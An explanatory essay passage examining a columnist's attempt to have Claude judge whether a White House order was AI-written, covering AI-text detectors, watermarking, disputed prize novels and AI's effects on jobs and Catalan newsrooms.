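That is defensible, though it sounds like a double standard. All these signs might appear in 80% of AI-written official texts and in 60% of those by human officials, who have always liked this style. If AI and people wrote equal numbers of such texts, the chance that AI wrote one with all the signs would be 80/(80 + 60), or 57%. If perhaps only 10% of human-written student essays showed them all, the chance for an essay would be 80/(80 + 10), or 89%. The remaining 11% chance that the student wrote it is a good reason to start with a conversation in the office rather than a fail.

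Claude also estimated that about 70% of the order was legal template text found in earlier orders, such as the opening formula and the general provisions at the end. Ganyet concludes that the order sounds mechanical because somebody drafted the template decades ago, "a human acting as a machine". He says an automatic detector would therefore give a false positive, and he reaches no clear verdict.

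A philologist made a similar point about literature and journalism in the newspaper Ara in 2026, after the writer Antoni Gelonch admitted using AI for an article. The philologist argued that machines can pass for people because so much human writing follows manuals and formulas.

Calling the result a false positive assumes a person wrote the order, which is what Ganyet was trying to find out. He can safely call it a false positive only for the template, because those passages existed before language models did. It would have been better to set the template aside and examine the remaining 30%. One could also check the 70% figure by counting how many runs of words the new order shares with old ones.

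In the column's summary, Ganyet contrasts the White House's name for software that people already use with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "controversial superintelligence", which has almost the same name. Ganyet calls Bostrom's superintelligence a hypothesis and a threat, since we may be unable to control it.

### Detectors and chatbots as judges

Whether Ganyet's false positive would occur depends on the detector. Some detectors measure perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model could choose from at each step. If a model gives every token of a legal formula a probability of 95%, the perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. For less familiar prose with a typical probability of 10%, it is 10. A simple detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI, which counts against any text that appears many times in the model's training data. Some detectors flagged the US Constitution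 in 2023 for this reason, and the template of an executive order is just as familiar.

Newer tools try to avoid this mistake. Binoculars compares two models' predictions to allow for subjects that make any text less predictable. Pangram is a classifier trained on human texts paired with AI imitations of the same subject and length. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors on nearly 2,000 human passages and on AI versions of them. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% and still catch AI text reliably. Ganyet's prediction is therefore plausible for an old detector but doubtful for a good recent one.

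Even a 0.5% error rate matters when a detector screens many people, because it will accuse about five of every 1,000 honest writers who enter a competition. In October 2026 the Spanish-language publisher Almadía faced such an accusation over *Donde el agua trabaja*, a prize-winning novel by David Silva Rojas. According to Fdez (2026), in *Quién vigila al vigilante*, the rules banned AI, and El País reported that Pangram attributed 99% of the book to AI. That figure is the share of the text that the detector assigned to AI, not the probability that the author cheated.

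Silva Rojas denied using AI, and El Español's *Pangram, el detector de IA que fiscaliza obras y cancela autores* (2026) stressed that Pangram is not infallible. Eandi Cuttica's *Com reconeixerem un escriptor després d'Almadía* (2026) reported that Almadía let the prize stand without showing any drafts. In *Donde la IA trabaja*, Marco (2026) then applied Binoculars and a stylometric analysis, which measures habits of style, and both gave the same result as Pangram. Three methods are stronger evidence than one, especially across a whole novel, where a chance error in one passage matters little. Drafts would still be better evidence, because they record how the book was written. La Nación's *¿Son fiables las herramientas que detectan textos generados con IA?* (2026) covered a similar dispute in France over the novel that won Thélyson Orélien the Fnac prize.

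Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text is less reliable than using a good detector. Claude has no record of who wrote the order and can only judge from the text, as Ganyet could. OpenAI has warned teachers that ChatGPT's answers to questions such as "did you write this?" have no basis in fact. In 2023 a lecturer at a Texas university asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, and withheld grades from those students for whom it answered yes.

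The wording of Ganyet's question made things harder, because a language model *could* have generated almost any text, and a request for reasons will usually produce some. He could have mixed the new order with nine from before 2020, removed the names, dates and template, and asked Claude which one looked most like AI. If Claude chose the new one, that would be some evidence, since chance alone would give the same result only one time in ten. Orders about older subjects would make the test fairer, because the words "Super Intelligence" give the date away.

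The signs themselves are more useful than this suggests. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use chatbots for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by AI, as half of them were. The majority vote of five readers was wrong about only one article. The readers noticed the stock vocabulary that Ganyet lists, but also considered how formal, clear and original the writing was. His signs work best when a reader who knows the genre weighs them alongside these qualities.

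These habits may also become less useful as signs of AI writing. Eandi Cuttica says that a group of three adjectives or a "not this but that" construction now makes readers suspicious even of a colleague's email, that some students run their own essays through a detector before handing them in, and that some writers write worse on purpose. People who use AI can also ask the model to avoid these habits.

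A watermark could identify AI text without relying on style. Farreras and Bracero reported in 2023 that OpenAI was testing one, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published that year, a secret key marks half the possible tokens (words or parts of words) as "green" at each step, and the program chooses green ones more often. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green tokens in 200. The probability of reaching 140 by chance is below one in ten million. But the developer has to add the watermark, and rewriting enough of the text can remove it. A watermark test could not have shown that a person wrote the White House order, because unmarked text may also come from a model that doesn't add watermarks.

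### Jobs and newsrooms

In these sources, Ganyet says less about work and very little about newsrooms. At a business breakfast on robots and social division in October 2018, he said that "we still don't know how to digitise common sense" (Costa, 2018). His reason was that we don't know ourselves well enough to pass it on to computers. Language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from examples, as they did with Catalan.

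In his 2023 slides, Ganyet sorted occupations into a grid.

| | Repetitive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Office workers, salespeople, radiologists, teachers | Managers, teachers, engineers, doctors |
| Manual | Labourers, mechanics, cashiers, warehouse pickers | Nurses, hairdressers, gardeners, plumbers |

The grid resembles one that the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used in 2003 to argue that computers replace people in routine tasks and assist them in the rest. The effects of generative AI on jobs fit it badly. American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology in 2025, although radiologists are in the repetitive column. Engineers are in the adaptive column, yet Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by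 nearly 20% since its peak in late 2022. The best thing in the grid is that Ganyet lists teachers twice, recognising that one job can contain both kinds of task.

The same researchers found a 13% relative fall in employment for that age group across all the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older colleagues held steady. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found no such effect in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2%. An average can hide losses among beginners, so the two results are compatible, but both predate the more capable AI agents of 2026. VIA Empresa's *La IA pot crear més feina de la que destrueix* (2026) cautiously concluded that more automation need not mean less employment, and that much depends on how people use the technology.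 Under Gates's reserve, which Ganyet endorses, people would decide part of that use in advance, though someone would have to pay for human care when a machine was cheaper.

In a study of the Catalan media, Díaz-Noci (2025) found that journalists feared losing their jobs or working under worse conditions, but also thought AI could help with repetitive tasks. He notes that media companies have moved from using their own tools towards depending on large language models. Respondents to a survey for Grup de Treball d'Intel·ligència Artificial's *Ús i impacte de la intel·ligència artificial en el periodisme* (2026) generated text with programs including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, all from American companies.

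Ganyet's own trial of ChatGPT, in which editing took longer than writing, covered only the work of producing text. Vitrià (2026), who works on AI with the Catalan public broadcaster, argues in *Quan ningú miri el Telenotícies* that the cost of finding things out matters more than the cost of writing them up. If reporting a news story costs €250 and writing it costs €50, free writing saves only a sixth of the total. Vitrià imagines a day when nobody watches the evening news on TV3, although people still want to know why the commuter trains have stopped again. They can find out without waiting until nine o'clock or opening a newspaper's website, but a reporter still has to ring the railway company.
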